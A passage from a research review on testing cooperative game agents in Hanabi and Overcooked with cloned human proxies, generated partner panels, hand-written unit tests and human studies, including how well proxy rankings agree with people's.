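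That best response averaged 23.2 points with the clone but only 16.7 with 56 people of mixed ability, so testing it with the clone alone would have overestimated it by more than six points. This is an extreme case because the agent had trained with the same clone that was used to test it, but it supports the worry that agents learn to exploit a clone's flaws. The agent built with the improved model averaged 17.2 with the same people, and its 0.5-point lead over the best response was well within the margin of error. In a further experiment with experts, it led by 22.2 to 21.2 (p = .097). Strengthening the model of people may have helped, but the evidence is weak, and the agent built with it also differed in its penalty and its use of search.

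The study's evidence is clearer on whether it matters which people a proxy imitates. Each participant also played with a human expert. Participants who were themselves experts averaged 23.1 with the human expert and 16.9 with the ordinary best response. Beginners did better with the ordinary best response, averaging 14.8, compared with 9.1 with the human expert. The groups were small (14 experts and 17 beginners), but the gaps are wide. The challenge's proxies imitate players who have learned a common system, so a high score with them is much stronger evidence of good play with that community than with beginners.

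### Safeguards and the first leaderboard

Before the challenge, Hanabi researchers tested agents with clones they had not released, so other laboratories could not repeat the tests. In *K-level Reasoning for Zero-Shot Coordination in Hanabi*, Cui, Hu and colleagues (2022) used a "Clone Bot" trained on 208,974 games from Board Game Arena, and Hu, Wu and colleagues had a similar one. Releasing a proxy also causes a problem, because anyone can then train an agent with the partner used to test it.

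Dizdarević and colleagues keep the proxies and most of the recordings private and let other teams' agents play with the proxies through an online interface. The interface gives the agents only the information a Hanabi player could see. A team registers its experiment in advance and receives a key for a single evaluation of 1,000 games for each player count, in every combination of seats. The results then go on a public leaderboard. Teams may train on 1,858 two-player and 1,221 three-player games.

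A thousand games are enough to make luck a minor factor. Scores run from 0 to 25, so their standard deviation cannot exceed 12.5, and the standard error of the average cannot exceed 0.4 points. But because the proxies are secret, outsiders cannot examine them for missing conventions or strange habits, and any errors in the proxies affect every entry's score.

These are the average scores of the agents that the researchers tested to open the leaderboard:

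| Agent | Human data | Two players | Three players |
|---|---|---|---|
| Off-belief learning | none | 21.04 | not tested |
| Best response to a small clone | public games | 19.41 | 11.89 |
| Fictitious Co-Play | none | 14.01 | 11.55 |
| Other-Play | none | 13.91 | 12.87 |
| Small clone with reinforcement learning | public games | 12.76 | 14.03 |
| Self-play | none | 10.16 | 6.34 |
| DeepSeek-R1, told the conventions | none | 9.91 | 14.62 |
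| Small clone | public games | 2.12 | 3.31 |

The small clone did worst with the proxies, although it was the best of the trained agents in the table at predicting human moves. The agent trained as a best response to that clone predicted human moves very badly but came second in two-player games. Accuracy at predicting people is therefore a poor guide to how well an agent works with the proxies, and it is also weaker evidence that a proxy is a realistic partner. These results also show that a clone far too weak to play the game can still be useful to train with.

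The method used to build the proxies needs a good clone to start from. It produced an agent with an average score of only 12.76 with two players when applied to the public games. A laboratory with a thousand recordings could not use this method to build a test partner as good as the proxies.

Off-belief learning, which leads the leaderboard, uses no human data. At its first level, the agent learns to interpret its partner's past moves as if they had been random, so it takes hints only literally. At each later level, it interprets past moves as if an agent from the level below had made them, and conventions build up in a fairly predictable order. Fukushima and Puphal found that agents at higher levels learn on their own that a color hint marks a card as playable, a convention that people on hanab.live also use heavily. This probably explains much of the method's success with the proxies. Even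 at level 5, one above the agent in the table, the agent rarely makes finesse-type plays. If the proxies have also lost the finesse convention, the leaderboard cannot show this weakness.

An agent's score depends a good deal on the proxy. Cui and colleagues report that off-belief learning averaged 16.0 with their Clone Bot, five points less than with the challenge's proxies. Other-Play, which discourages arbitrary conventions, averaged 8.6 with the Clone Bot and 13.9 with the proxies. Off-belief learning scored higher with both partners, but the distance to a perfect score was very different. The challenge's proxies are stronger players and also imitate a different community, so the difference could come from reinforcement learning, from the recordings, or from both.

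The results for DeepSeek-R1, a language model from early 2025, deserve the least weight. It played only 100 games, so its three-player lead of 0.6 points over the next agent could easily be luck. The list of components in the published prompt also swaps the numbers of hint tokens and lives, although the prompt gives the right limits elsewhere. Access to the conventions raised its two-player score from 5.43 to 9.91.

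### Other remedies for weak clones

Where recordings are scarce, a team can reverse the order of training by first training an agent through self-play and then fitting it to human data. Yang and colleagues call this an optimal behavior prior, and it produced the better of their two clones of a simulated person. They argue in Bayesian terms that starting with random weights amounts to assuming people act at random, and that a few recordings cannot correct this assumption. If the initial agent can already cook, training on the recordings only needs to capture how people fall short of optimal play. In some versions they froze every layer except the last, which slightly improved the fit to held-out data.

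This method finishes by training on human data, whereas the Hanabi proxies finish by training for score. But the starting agent has to play somewhat like a person. Yang and colleagues observe that self-play agents and people follow similar strategies in Overcooked and differ mainly in speed. In Hanabi, a self-play agent would start with its own conventions, and training on a small set of human recordings might not remove them.

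A clone can also fail by blending the people it learned from. If half the players always go left around a counter and half always go right, a simple clone may choose again at each step and behave like nobody in the data. The model of Hu, Wu and colleagues partly addresses this with a skill setting that lets one network imitate weaker or stronger players.

Trivedi, Sharma and Parkes (2026), in *Inner Speech as Behavior Guides*, separate styles by adding a representation m of what the player intends:

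p(a | s) = ∫ p(a | s, m) · p(m | s) dm

Trivedi and colleagues use a model that handles both images and text to describe the different behaviors in the recordings. One network learns to generate such a description from recent play, and another chooses actions that fit both the situation and the description. The description stays fixed for several steps, so the imitator can keep to one style for a while. A tester can also supply a description to request a particular kind of partner, and so could test an agent separately with cautious and hasty players. In Overcooked, these imitators scored higher with human proxies than other cloned agents did, but they were not tested with people.

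## The case for test partners generated without human data

Behavior cloning can copy only people whose play has been recorded, and recordings are scarce. Knott and colleagues considered cloning each of their recorded players separately, which would have preserved the differences between them, but no single player had produced enough data. They instead trained all the clones on pooled games and varied only the starting weights.

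Some researchers conclude that test partners should be designed to differ from one another, and that a training program can generate them without recording anyone. No partner has to resemble a particular person. These researchers hope that a sufficiently varied panel will include a partner similar to whichever one the agent later meets.

### Fictitious Co-Play

The idea gained support from a training method called Fictitious Co-Play. In *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data*, Strouse, McKee and colleagues (2021) tested whether an agent could learn to work with people by practicing with varied programs instead of a clone. They used the five original Overcooked kitchens, with tomatoes in place of onions.

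The researchers first trained 32 agents separately by self-play, each from different starting weights, so that they could develop different habits. For example, two agents that meet head-on can pass each other by both stepping left or both stepping right, and separate training runs may settle on different sides. The researchers kept three versions of each agent: the untrained network, a version that scored about half as much as the finished agent, and the finished agent. The earlier versions serve as less skilled partners and require no extra training. A new agent then trained with all 96 versions, which no longer learned, so it had to adapt to them. Its network has a memory, so it can infer during a game what sort of partner it has.

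Strouse and colleagues tested this agent with three kinds of partner it had not encountered in training. The first was a human proxy, cloned from half of their recordings. The second was a group of 60 self-play agents with new starting weights, four network designs and three stages of training. The third was the five agents from this group that had no training and so played badly. For comparison, they also tested a self-play agent, an agent from a population of 32 that had trained together, and a human-aware agent that had trained with a clone built from the other half of the recordings.

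Fictitious Co-Play delivered the most soups with all three kinds of partner. Its lead with the self-play and untrained agents is weak evidence, because it had practiced with agents like them. The human-aware agent should have had the advantage with the proxy, since it had practiced with a very similar clone, but Fictitious Co-Play still did better. However, the researchers had recorded only five games per kitchen to train the clones, and an agent that had practiced with a better clone might have been a stronger competitor.

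When the researchers left the partners' less skilled earlier versions out of training, average deliveries fell from 10.6 to 4.7 with the proxy and from 8.6 to 1.0 with the untrained agents. Adding more network designs to the full set of partners did not improve the results.

### The study with 114 people

Strouse and colleagues then recruited 114 people online. Each played 20 one-minute games with a shuffled sequence of agents and kitchens, and after every second game said which of the last two partners they preferred. People delivered significantly more soups with Fictitious Co-Play than with any of the other three agents (p < .001 for each). They also preferred it to all three, although the preference over the human-aware agent was barely significant (p = .047).

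The human-aware and population-trained agents did not differ significantly in deliveries, but people preferred the human-aware one (p = .003). Tests with simulated partners could not have shown this preference, because neither clones nor generated partners have opinions to report. One participant wrote that some partners seemed to know they had to move around the participant, while others got stuck until the participant moved away. Fictitious Co-Play spent 35% of its time moving, more than any other agent, and used the two pots about as evenly as people did, while the other agents strongly favored one pot.

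These results mainly support variety in training. A partner that prepares an agent well for people may not accurately predict how the agent will do with them, which is what a test partner is for. All three kinds of test partner did pick the agent that people scored highest with, but that agent was well ahead, so this was not a demanding test.

The number of partners needed probably also depends on the game. In Overcooked, average deliveries with the proxy rose from 8.4 to 10.6 as the number of self-play agents in training went from 4 to 32, then leveled off. Strouse and colleagues warn that more complex games may require an unrealistically large number of partners. Hanabi may be one of these games, since Fictitious Co-Play did so poorly with the proxies of Dizdarević and colleagues.

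### Partners with private preferences

All 32 agents in Fictitious Co-Play trained to maximize the game's score, so they differ in habits and skill but share a goal that people may not have. Yu, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased*, demonstrate the problem in a kitchen called Distant Tomato. A soup of three onions earns the same reward as a soup of three tomatoes, but a mixed soup earns nothing. The tomatoes are far away, so every partner in their version of Fictitious Co-Play learned to cook only onions. When the resulting agent met someone who liked cooking tomatoes, it dropped onions into their half-filled pot and ruined the soup.

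Their method, hidden-utility self-play, gives each practice partner a private reward:

R_w(s, a) = φ(s, a)ᵀw

Here s is the situation and a is the pair of actions the two players take. The vector φ records which events those actions cause, such as picking up a dish or putting a tomato in a pot, and w gives the weight of each event in the partner's reward. The partner trains to maximize R_w while a second agent trains with it to maximize the game's score. Yu and colleagues drew random values of w to produce 36 partners per kitchen and kept the 18 that differed most in how often each event occurred. They added 18 partners trained only to maximize the game's score, then trained the final agent with the combined 36.

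They also proved that for any fixed way of playing, some private reward makes it an equilibrium strategy. But the proof constructs that reward from the player's action probabilities in every situation, so it does not show that a short list of events is enough. The proof also does not cover people who change how they play as they get to know a partner.

Yu and colleagues make a related objection, that cloned proxies do not cover the full range of human play. For each game in the 2019 recordings and each game played by the clones, they calculated the share of onions that a given player put in the pots and the share of soups that the player delivered. On a plot of these figures, the clones' games covered only part of the area that the human games covered. The researchers did not measure the gap, but it is easy to see. A clone that always does about half the cooking, for example, cannot be used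 to test how an agent copes with a partner who does nearly all of it.

The researchers tested the agents with scripted partners that had strong preferences, including one that only puts tomatoes in pots and one that keeps placing onions on counters. They also recruited 60 volunteers, 12 for each of five kitchens. The table shows average scores for three kinds of agent. The maximum-entropy variant is a version of Fictitious Co-Play that rewards practice partners for differing from one another. Scores are comparable only within a row, because the researchers slowed the agents down in games with people.

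| Kitchen and test partner | Fictitious Co-Play | Maximum-entropy variant | Hidden-utility self-play |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counter Circuit, clone | 94 | 110 | 107 |
| Counter Circuit, onions-on-counters script | 64 | 89 | 107 |
| Counter Circuit, people | 123 | 136 | 157 |
| Distant Tomato, tomato script | 16 | 20 | 278 |
| Distant Tomato, people | 336 | 328 | 319 |

In Counter Circuit, the maximum-entropy variant and hidden-utility self-play scored about the same with the clone, but people delivered roughly one more soup per game with hidden-utility self-play. Tests with the script also showed this difference. Hidden-utility self-play was better at passing onions across the middle counter, and a partner that never uses that counter cannot test this skill.

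In Distant Tomato, the script exaggerated the difference between agents. With the tomato script as a partner, hidden-utility self-play scored more than ten times as much as the other agents, but with people it scored no better than they did. The researchers had told the volunteers to score as high as possible, which in this kitchen means cooking onions, so few games can have depended on a preference for tomatoes. In an earlier stage, when the same volunteers played freely and ranked the agents, they strongly preferred hidden-utility self-play in this kitchen. A test partner with an unusual preference can therefore reveal a real weakness, but not how often it will matter.

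### Choosing the test partners

Yu and colleagues generated partners for training and wrote their test partners by hand. Wang and colleagues use a similar method to generate the test partners themselves. Their toolkit, ZSC-Eval, adds the private preferences to the game's score r:

r_w(s, a) = r(s, a) + φ(s, a)ᵀw

If a partner's weight for putting an ingredient in a pot is −20, filling the pot alone would lose it 60 points to gain the 20 for a soup. It should learn to leave the pot to the agent and perhaps fetch dishes or deliver soups instead. Other partners get a bonus for picking up onions, or a small penalty for standing still. Because the formula still includes r, partners still have a reason to help finish soups. To keep them from becoming too strange, no weight can exceed 20 in size, and at most three events can have nonzero weights.

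These precautions address a problem that Knott and colleagues had described. In a cooperative game, a partner trained to find an agent's weaknesses by making it fail could just stand in front of the serving counter, and the score would be zero whatever the agent did.

Each partner trains together with a second agent that maximizes r alone, becoming an approximate best response to that partner. Wang and colleagues generated up to 194 such pairs per kitchen and discarded any that could not deliver a soup. Many of the remaining partners were near duplicates, so testing with all of them would have unfairly favored an agent that happened to suit a common type.

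The researchers therefore chose a smaller set of partners by comparing the best response to each partner instead of the partners themselves. Two partners can behave very differently and still require the same thing of an agent. One might scatter dishes over the counters while another stands in a corner, and in both cases the agent has to do the cooking. A panel with both would test much the same skill twice.

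For each best response i, a vector θᵢ records how often each event occurs in its games. The similarity of two best responses is Kᵢⱼ = θᵢ · θⱼ, and the diversity of a set is the determinant of the matrix K. For example, with only two events, filling pots and delivering soups, the determinant is 1 if one best response only fills pots, θ₁ = (1, 0), and another only delivers, θ₂ = (0, 1). If θ₂ is instead (0.8, 0.6), both mostly fill pots, and the determinant falls to 0.36. If the two vectors are identical, it is 0. A program samples many sets, favoring those with a large determinant, and keeps the most diverse one it finds. To vary skill as well, the researchers added earlier versions of the chosen partners that scored about half as much, for a total of 20 or 30 test partners per kitchen.

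### Scoring an agent against the best response

An average of raw scores gives the most weight to partners with whom high scores are possible. Suppose a panel has two partners, a skilled one with whom the best possible score is 200 and a slow one with whom it is 40. Agent A scores 160 with the skilled partner and 12 with the slow one. Agent B scores 120 and 40. Agent A has the higher average, 86 to 80, even though it does badly with the slow partner and agent B gets the best possible score with that partner.

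Wang and colleagues avoid this by dividing each score by that of the best response to the same partner. If J(a, b) is the average score of a and b as a pair, then for agent π and partner h,

proximity = J(π, h) / J(best response to h, h)

Agent A gets 160/200 = 0.80 and 12/40 = 0.30, an average of 0.55. Agent B gets 0.60 and 1.00, an average of 0.80. The ratio follows the same idea as the gold standard agent of Carroll and colleagues, who needed to train only one because they had one proxy. The ratio is less stable for weak partners, because if the best response earns 40 points, one soup changes it by 0.5.

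Measured by the ratio, agents came closer to the best response with the less skilled half of the panel than with the more skilled half, and training with more partners helped less with the skilled ones. Raw scores can hide this pattern because they tend to be higher with skilled partners, so an agent can seem to work well with them while falling far short of the best possible score.

Wang and colleagues combine the ratios by averaging only the middle half. This reduces the effect of noise, but if an agent failed completely with five of 20 partners, the average would exclude all five results. Detecting such failures is a main reason for using a varied panel. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Tackling Cooperative Incompatibility for Zero-Shot Human-AI Coordination*, point out that an agent trained to maximize its average over a population can remain unable to work with some members of that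 population. They give the agent more practice with the partners that are hardest to work with. A tester could address the same concern by reporting the lowest ratios alongside the average.

Wang and colleagues report that their panel ranked training methods much as people did in two kitchens, but their larger benchmark may favor one of the methods it tests. The benchmark compares seven training methods in nine kitchens, at three population sizes. Hidden-utility self-play came first in 13 of the 27 comparisons, more than any other method. This method builds its practice partners in almost the same way as ZSC-Eval builds its test partners, from weighted lists of mostly the same events. Some of its lead may therefore come from this similarity, just as the human-aware agent of 2019 may have benefited from practicing with a clone like the one that tested it. Wang and colleagues acknowledge the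 similarity and point to their different selection method and tighter limits on the weights, but these changes don't make the two sets of partners independent.

The benchmark also showed that varied partners are not much use in kitchens that allow little variety in how they are played. In Forced Coordination and Asymmetric Advantages, all the methods scored about the same, and even self-play did well. The methods differed more in kitchens the researchers added, which require more passing of ingredients or more than one recipe.

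### The list of behaviors

The main objection to generated partners is that someone has to list the behaviors people might prefer. Yu and colleagues say writing this list requires knowledge of the game, and Wang and colleagues concede that the list is hard to make complete and may not fully represent the partners an agent will meet.

Their own list for Overcooked has a gap of this kind. It covers picking things up, putting them down, filling pots, delivering, moving and standing still, but not the direction a player walks around a loop. In Coordination Ring, the volunteers in Yu and colleagues' study complained most about partners who blocked their way, which two players can avoid by walking in the same direction. A generated partner may develop a preferred direction by chance, but the method does not ensure that the panel includes partners for both directions.

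Wang and colleagues reply that choosing rewards takes much less work than writing partners by hand, because the training program works out the moves. Their reply is convincing about effort. They applied the method to a simulated football drill with three attackers against a defender and a goalkeeper, using a list of only six events. Writing several realistic attackers by hand would have been far harder. In this drill, the self-play agent reached a ratio of 0.20, and the other methods reached between 0.66 and 0.81. Some effort remains because every partner needs its own training run, and Yu and colleagues name computation as a major limitation of their method.

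Wang and colleagues suggest that language models could fill gaps in the list by proposing rewards automatically. A language model might well propose a reward for walking direction. But even a complete list would not show how many people have each preference, and without human data a tester can only guess. ZSC-Eval treats all its partners as equally likely, so a habit that one person in a thousand has can count as much as one that half of all players share. A clone, by contrast, learns which habits are common among the recorded players but may miss the rare ones.

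### Hand-written tests

The unit tests of Knott and colleagues also rely on a hand-made list, but the tester does not have to judge what a good score would be with an unusual partner, because the agent either does the right thing within a time limit or fails. These are their ten kinds of test:

| What the test varies | Situation | Right response |
|---|---|---|
| Kitchen | A finished soup is on a counter | Deliver it |
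| Kitchen | A dish or onion the agent needs is on a counter | Pick it up |
| Kitchen | The agent is holding the wrong object | Put it down |
| Kitchen | The agent is in an unlikely place | Carry on as normal |
| Kitchen | The counters hold an unlikely number of objects | Carry on as normal |
| Partner | The partner blocks a dispenser the agent needs | Take the object from a counter |
| Partner | Both hold the same object, and the partner is closer to using it | Put it down |
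| Partner | The agent is in the partner's way | Move aside |
| Partner, over time | The partner stands still | Take over the partner's tasks |
| Partner, over time | The partner acts at random | Take over the partner's tasks |

A test belongs to the "kitchen" group if the right response would be much the same with any partner. The "over time" tests form a separate group because an agent should need memory to pass them, since it cannot tell from a single moment whether a partner has stopped playing or is only pausing. The separation is imperfect, because the hand-built planner had no such memory and still did better on these tests than any of the trained agents, whose networks had it.

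The researchers first brainstormed situations, then turned each into concrete cases. They also watched trained agents play, played with them while deliberately acting in ways people rarely do, and wrote new tests for the failures they found. Each situation has several versions, with objects and players in slightly different places, because a trained agent can pass one version and fail another that a person would consider equivalent. The score is the average success rate over 50 runs.

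Agents trained with a single planner and agents trained with a single clone had almost the same average score with the panel of 20 test partners. But the planner-trained agents did better on the kitchen tests, probably because a planner acts sensibly in situations that never occurred in the recordings, so the agent encounters more of those situations in practice. The advantage disappeared once both kinds of agent started their practice games from situations in human play.

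The tests can cover only situations with a single right response. If the partner is holding a dish, the agent should fetch an onion for the unfilled pot. If the partner's hands are empty, either a dish or an onion could be right, depending on how the partner likes to play. The researchers suggest that later tests could accept any of several reasonable responses. Such a test would still pass an agent that fetched a dish when its partner was about to fetch one too.

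## The case for testing with people, and how far proxies agree with them

An agent's score with a clone, a strengthened clone or a generated partner is only as informative as that partner is humanlike. Some researchers conclude that agents must ultimately be judged by testing them with people, and that proxies should at most screen candidates beforehand. Kulveit and colleagues take this view of any AI system close to deployment. In *Learning to Cooperate with Humans using Generative Agents*, Liang, Chen and colleagues (2024) call tests with people the "gold standard" for Overcooked agents and refuse to judge some agents by their scores with a proxy. Even Wang and colleagues, whose toolkit generates test partners without human data, describe the toolkit as a supplement to human evaluation.

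### Agents that have practiced with a clone

Liang and colleagues use a cloned proxy to test agents that trained only with simulated partners, but they object to using one to test agents that trained with a clone, such as the human-aware agent of Carroll and colleagues. These agents may have learned to exploit faults that the clone shares with the proxy but not with people.

Their own training method, GAMMA, replaces the single clone with a partner model that can imitate many styles of play. The model is a variational autoencoder, which has two networks. An encoder reads a recorded game τ and summarizes the player's style in 16 numbers, written z. A decoder takes z and the player's history so far, hₜ, and gives a probability for each possible next action. Training maximizes

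E[Σₜ log p(aₜ | z, hₜ)] − β · KL(q(z | τ) ‖ N(0, I))

The first term is ordinary behavior cloning with the style as an extra input. The second is a penalty that keeps the encoder's estimates of the style, q(z | τ), close to a standard normal distribution. A random draw from that distribution is then likely to produce a plausible player, including one whose style lies between two recorded styles. The program draws a new z for each practice game, so the agent plays each game with a new partner.

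The recorded games can come from people or simulated agents. Human recordings are scarce, so the strongest version of GAMMA first learns from 100,000 games between simulated agents. It then adjusts to a small set of human games and samples styles close to the average in those games.

In a supplementary experiment, Liang and colleagues paired this version of GAMMA and a clone-trained agent with a held-out proxy. GAMMA finished with no clear advantage, although it learned faster. But when paired with people in Counter Circuit, it averaged 91 points to the clone-trained agent's 54, a difference of nearly two soups in a one-minute game. Testing only with the proxy would have missed that gap. In a second kitchen, the averages with people were 93 and 85, which were not significantly different (p = .43), so the proxy was not misleading there.

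### The study with 80 people

These human scores come from 80 people whom Liang and colleagues recruited online. They played with nine agents in random order, and each game used one of the agent's five training runs. The second kitchen, Multi-strategy Counter, adds tomatoes to Counter Circuit, and a player who puts the wrong ingredient in a pot can ruin the soup.

The table shows average scores with people. "Direct" means the agent practiced with the listed partners themselves, and "GAMMA" means it practiced with a generative model of them. CoMeDi trains partners to have incompatible habits without sabotaging the game.

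| Source of practice partners | Counter Circuit, direct | Counter Circuit, GAMMA | Multi-strategy, direct | Multi-strategy, GAMMA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fictitious Co-Play | 26 | 58 | 34 | 65 |
| CoMeDi | 57 | 72 | 27 | 35 |
| Maximum-entropy population | 76 | 81 | 64 | 88 |
| Human recordings | 54 | 60 | 85 | 78 |
| Maximum-entropy population and human recordings | – | 91 | – | 93 |

For the three simulated populations, GAMMA raised the average in all six comparisons, and five of the increases were significant. The proxy results had also favored GAMMA, which did as well or better in every kitchen. The proxy therefore predicted well whether this change would help agents that had never practiced with a clone. The overall improvement is smaller than the paper's text suggests. The text reports that the strongest version led the best competing methods by 60% and 43%, but the leads calculated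 from the published scores are 20% and 9%.

The row for human recordings conflicts with an earlier result. In 2021, Strouse and colleagues found that people delivered more soups with Fictitious Co-Play than with an agent trained with a clone. In the newer study, the clone-trained agent scored at least twice as much as Fictitious Co-Play in both kitchens. In Multi-strategy Counter, it scored highest of the four agents without GAMMA, 21 points ahead of the maximum-entropy agent.

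The two studies gave the methods very different resources, which in each case favored the method that won. Strouse and colleagues had 32 self-play agents but only five human games per kitchen, while Liang and colleagues had eight self-play agents, 15 long human games for Counter Circuit and 38 shorter ones for Multi-strategy Counter. The newer result also depends on the kitchen, since the maximum-entropy agent beat the clone-trained one by 23 points in Counter Circuit. A test with people compares particular agents, but it can't show which training method would win with more partners or more recordings.

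### Five agents and 120 possible orders

Screening depends on rank agreement, which is how closely the order of agents' scores with a test partner matches the order of their scores with people. The scores themselves don't have to be accurate. If a proxy scores every agent 30 points too low, a laboratory can still use it to choose the best one.

Wang and colleagues measured how far proxies agree with people. They recruited 152 people through a university and kept the data of 145, each of whom played one game with each of seven agents in two kitchens. The order of agents and kitchens was random. For five of the agents, they published how the agents ranked when playing with people and with three kinds of simulated partner: a cloned human proxy, a panel they generated themselves, and a set of self-play agents.

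| Kitchen and test partner | Hidden-utility self-play | Maximum-entropy | Fictitious Co-Play | Cooperative open-ended learning | Self-play | Spearman's coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coordination Ring, people | 3 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 | – |
| Coordination Ring, human proxy | 2 | 1 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 0.90 |
| Coordination Ring, generated panel | 2 | 1 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 0.90 |
| Coordination Ring, self-play agents | 4 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 5 | 0.70 |
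| Counter Circuit, people | 1 | 3 | 2 | 4 | 5 | – |
| Counter Circuit, human proxy | 3 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 0.60 |
| Counter Circuit, generated panel | 1 | 3 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 1.00 |
| Counter Circuit, self-play agents | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 5 | 0.10 |

Spearman's coefficient runs from 1 for identical orders to −1 for opposite ones. If d is the difference between an agent's two ranks and n is the number of agents, then

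r = 1 − 6 Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

In Coordination Ring, Fictitious Co-Play came second with people and hidden-utility self-play came third. With the proxy, these two swapped places, and the other three agents kept the same ranks. The squared rank differences sum to 2, and the denominator for five agents is 5 × 24 = 120, so r = 1 − (6 × 2)/120 = 0.90. The generated panel gave the same order as the proxy, so its coefficient is also 0.90.

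In Counter Circuit, hidden-utility self-play ranked first with people and the maximum-entropy agent ranked third. These two ranks were swapped with the proxy, and the others were unchanged. Each swapped agent contributes a squared rank difference of 4, so r = 1 − (6 × 8)/120 = 0.60. The order from the generated panel matched the human order exactly, for a coefficient of 1.00.

These results favor the generated panel, but five agents are too few to prove much. Of the 120 ways to order them, one matches the human order perfectly, and four others differ from it only by swapping two neighbors, which gives 0.90. A random order would therefore reach 0.90 or more 5 times out of 120, or about 4% of the time. It would reach 0.60 or more 21 times out of 120, or 17.5% of the time, so the proxy's result in Counter Circuit could easily be due to chance.

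Even this calculation favors the proxy, because one of the ranks was easy to predict. Self-play came last with every partner in both kitchens, as anyone who knew the 2019 results would have expected. With self-play fixed in last place, only 24 orders remain, and 4 of them reach 0.90. A random order of the other four agents would then do at least as well as the proxy one time in six in Coordination Ring and 11 times in 24 in Counter Circuit.

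Testing more agents would help. With ten, even a rank correlation of 0.60 or higher would occur by chance less than 5% of the time. Wang and colleagues had already collected human games with two more agents, and ranking all seven would have given 5,040 possible orders instead of 120. Ranks also ignore the size of the gaps between scores. If two agents score 120 and 121 with people, swapping them lowers the correlation as much as swapping neighbors that score 60 and 120.

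The proxy's mistake in Counter Circuit is stronger evidence than its coefficient, because Yu and colleagues' clone also failed to show the advantage of hidden-utility self-play there, in a study with different participants. The two clones were probably similar, since Wang and colleagues built on Yu and colleagues' code, so this looks like a consistent weakness of clones in that kitchen. The panel's perfect match may be partly luck. The panel resembles hidden-utility self-play and so could favor that method, and people in Counter Circuit happened to do best with it too.

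### Studies from 2025 and 2026

Later papers often report results with both a cloned proxy and people, but they mainly let readers compare which method won with each. Chaudhary, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Human-AI Coordination through Online Adversarial Training and Generative Models*, found only partial agreement between the two. Their method, GOAT, searches GAMMA's styles for partners that the agent handles badly. It looks for partners that score much higher with a copy of themselves than with the agent, so that it doesn't choose partners that are simply incompetent. The generative model stays fixed during the search, which keeps the partners from learning to sabotage.

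With the proxy, GOAT clearly beat four other methods in both Counter Circuit and Multi-strategy Counter. With 40 people, it led by a wide margin in Multi-strategy Counter, but in Counter Circuit it had no significant lead over GAMMA (p = .35) or the maximum-entropy agent (p = 1.0). Chaudhary and colleagues suggest that all three were close to the best possible score in Counter Circuit, which is plausible because a capable person can make up for an agent's small failings. They also call the methods statistically equivalent, but a nonsignificant difference among 40 people doesn't establish equivalence.

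Kang and colleagues report the closest match between clone and human results. They tested seven methods in all five original kitchens, first with a clone and then with 40 people, who each played 35 one-minute games. Their method, which trains partners to avoid randomly chosen situations and so find other ways of doing the task, came first in every kitchen with both the clone and the people. They show the scores only in a chart, so the order of the other six methods is hard to compare precisely. Zhang and colleagues' method also came first with both.

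Agreement on the winner is weaker evidence than it may seem, because the researchers in each of these studies were testing their own new method, and researchers usually refine a method in simulation before they pay people to play with it. A method that did badly with the proxy would probably never reach the human study. Published studies can therefore show that a proxy overrates an agent, but they will rarely show that a proxy wrongly rejects a good one.

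Almost all of this evidence also comes from one game, Overcooked. *OvercookedV2* (Gessler, Ellis and colleagues, 2025) argues that agents fail with new partners in Overcooked largely because their training covered too few situations, not because coordination itself is difficult. It calls the game unsuitable as a benchmark for zero-shot coordination and offers a harder version. If this is right, a proxy can do well in Overcooked by leading agents into unfamiliar situations, without reproducing human conventions in detail, but that would not be enough in Hanabi.

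*Cognitively Constrained Partners for Zero-Shot Coordination in Real-Time Partitioned Control* (Simmons, De Ath and Everson, 2026) describes a planned human study that will directly test whether agents rank in the same order with simulated partners as with people. The study uses a game in which one partner fires a lunar lander's main engine and the other fires its side thrusters. The simulated partners are not cloned from human play but learn the game under limits taken from research on human reaction times and perception, so the study will test simulated evaluation in general, not behavior cloning in particular.

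### Trust, frustration and preference

A score leaves out much of what people care about in a partner. Liang and colleagues point out that people can adapt to a poor agent and finish the task themselves, which narrows the gap in scores between good and bad agents. They therefore asked participants whether each agent adapted to them, whether it acted like a person and whether it was frustrating. One participant complained that the clone-trained agent ignored onions they had set out for it and kept getting in the way.

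Games with a proxy can reveal some signs of these problems. Kang and colleagues counted collisions per delivery in their human games, and a program could count them as easily in games with a clone. But two players who collide equally often with a partner may mind it to very different degrees. Only a person can say how smooth the game felt, and Kang and colleagues had players rate that separately on a seven-point scale. A laboratory could train a second model to predict such ratings from recorded games, but it would have to check that model against people too.

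Ratings usually follow scores. Participants in Zhang and colleagues' study rated the highest-scoring agent as the most adaptable and the least frustrating. *Partially Observable Zero-shot coordination by Predicting Intention of Partner* (2026) likewise reports that its agent did better on both task performance and subjective measures. In Wang and colleagues' study, participants' rankings of how well the agents cooperated were generally consistent with the scores. However, the participants could see their score during the game and earned a bonus for reaching 160 points, which may have influenced their opinions.

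When ratings and scores do disagree, a proxy can favor the wrong agent. In Multi-strategy Counter, the agent that practiced with GAMMA's model of human recordings scored eight points lower than the one that practiced with a plain clone, but Liang and colleagues found that people rated it more favorably. The difference in scores was not significant, so a designer could reasonably choose the agent that people liked more. Strouse and colleagues reported a similar case.

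Agents that score higher also may not earn more trust. *Modeling Latent Partner Strategies for Adaptive Zero-Shot Human-Agent Collaboration* (2025), an earlier version of *Adaptively Coordinating with Novel Partners via Learned Latent Strategies*, describes a study in which 119 people played with three agents for four minutes each, then rated workload, trust, satisfaction and how fluently the team worked. The proposed agent scored significantly higher than both GAMMA and a best response to a population of simulated partners, but the paper reports a significant advantage in trust and fluency only over the best response. The study may have missed a smaller advantage over GAMMA, because its degrees of freedom imply that the ratings included only about 64 people after exclusions, compared with 86 for the scores.

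### The reply from proxy users

Researchers who use proxies mostly accept that testing with people is better, but argue that nobody can do it often enough or repeat it exactly. Wang and colleagues paid participants about 59 yuan each, a total of about 8,500 yuan (about $1,200) for the 145 whose data they kept, and got 145 games per agent in each kitchen. With their generated partners, they ran 5,000 games per agent in most kitchens, with agents from five training runs each playing 50 games with each of 20 partners. Chaudhary and colleagues used their proxy to track each agent's progress throughout training, which would be impractical with live participants.

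The extra games give a more precise estimate only of how well the agent does with that proxy. If playing with the proxy never requires a certain skill, neither 50 games nor 5,000 will test it.

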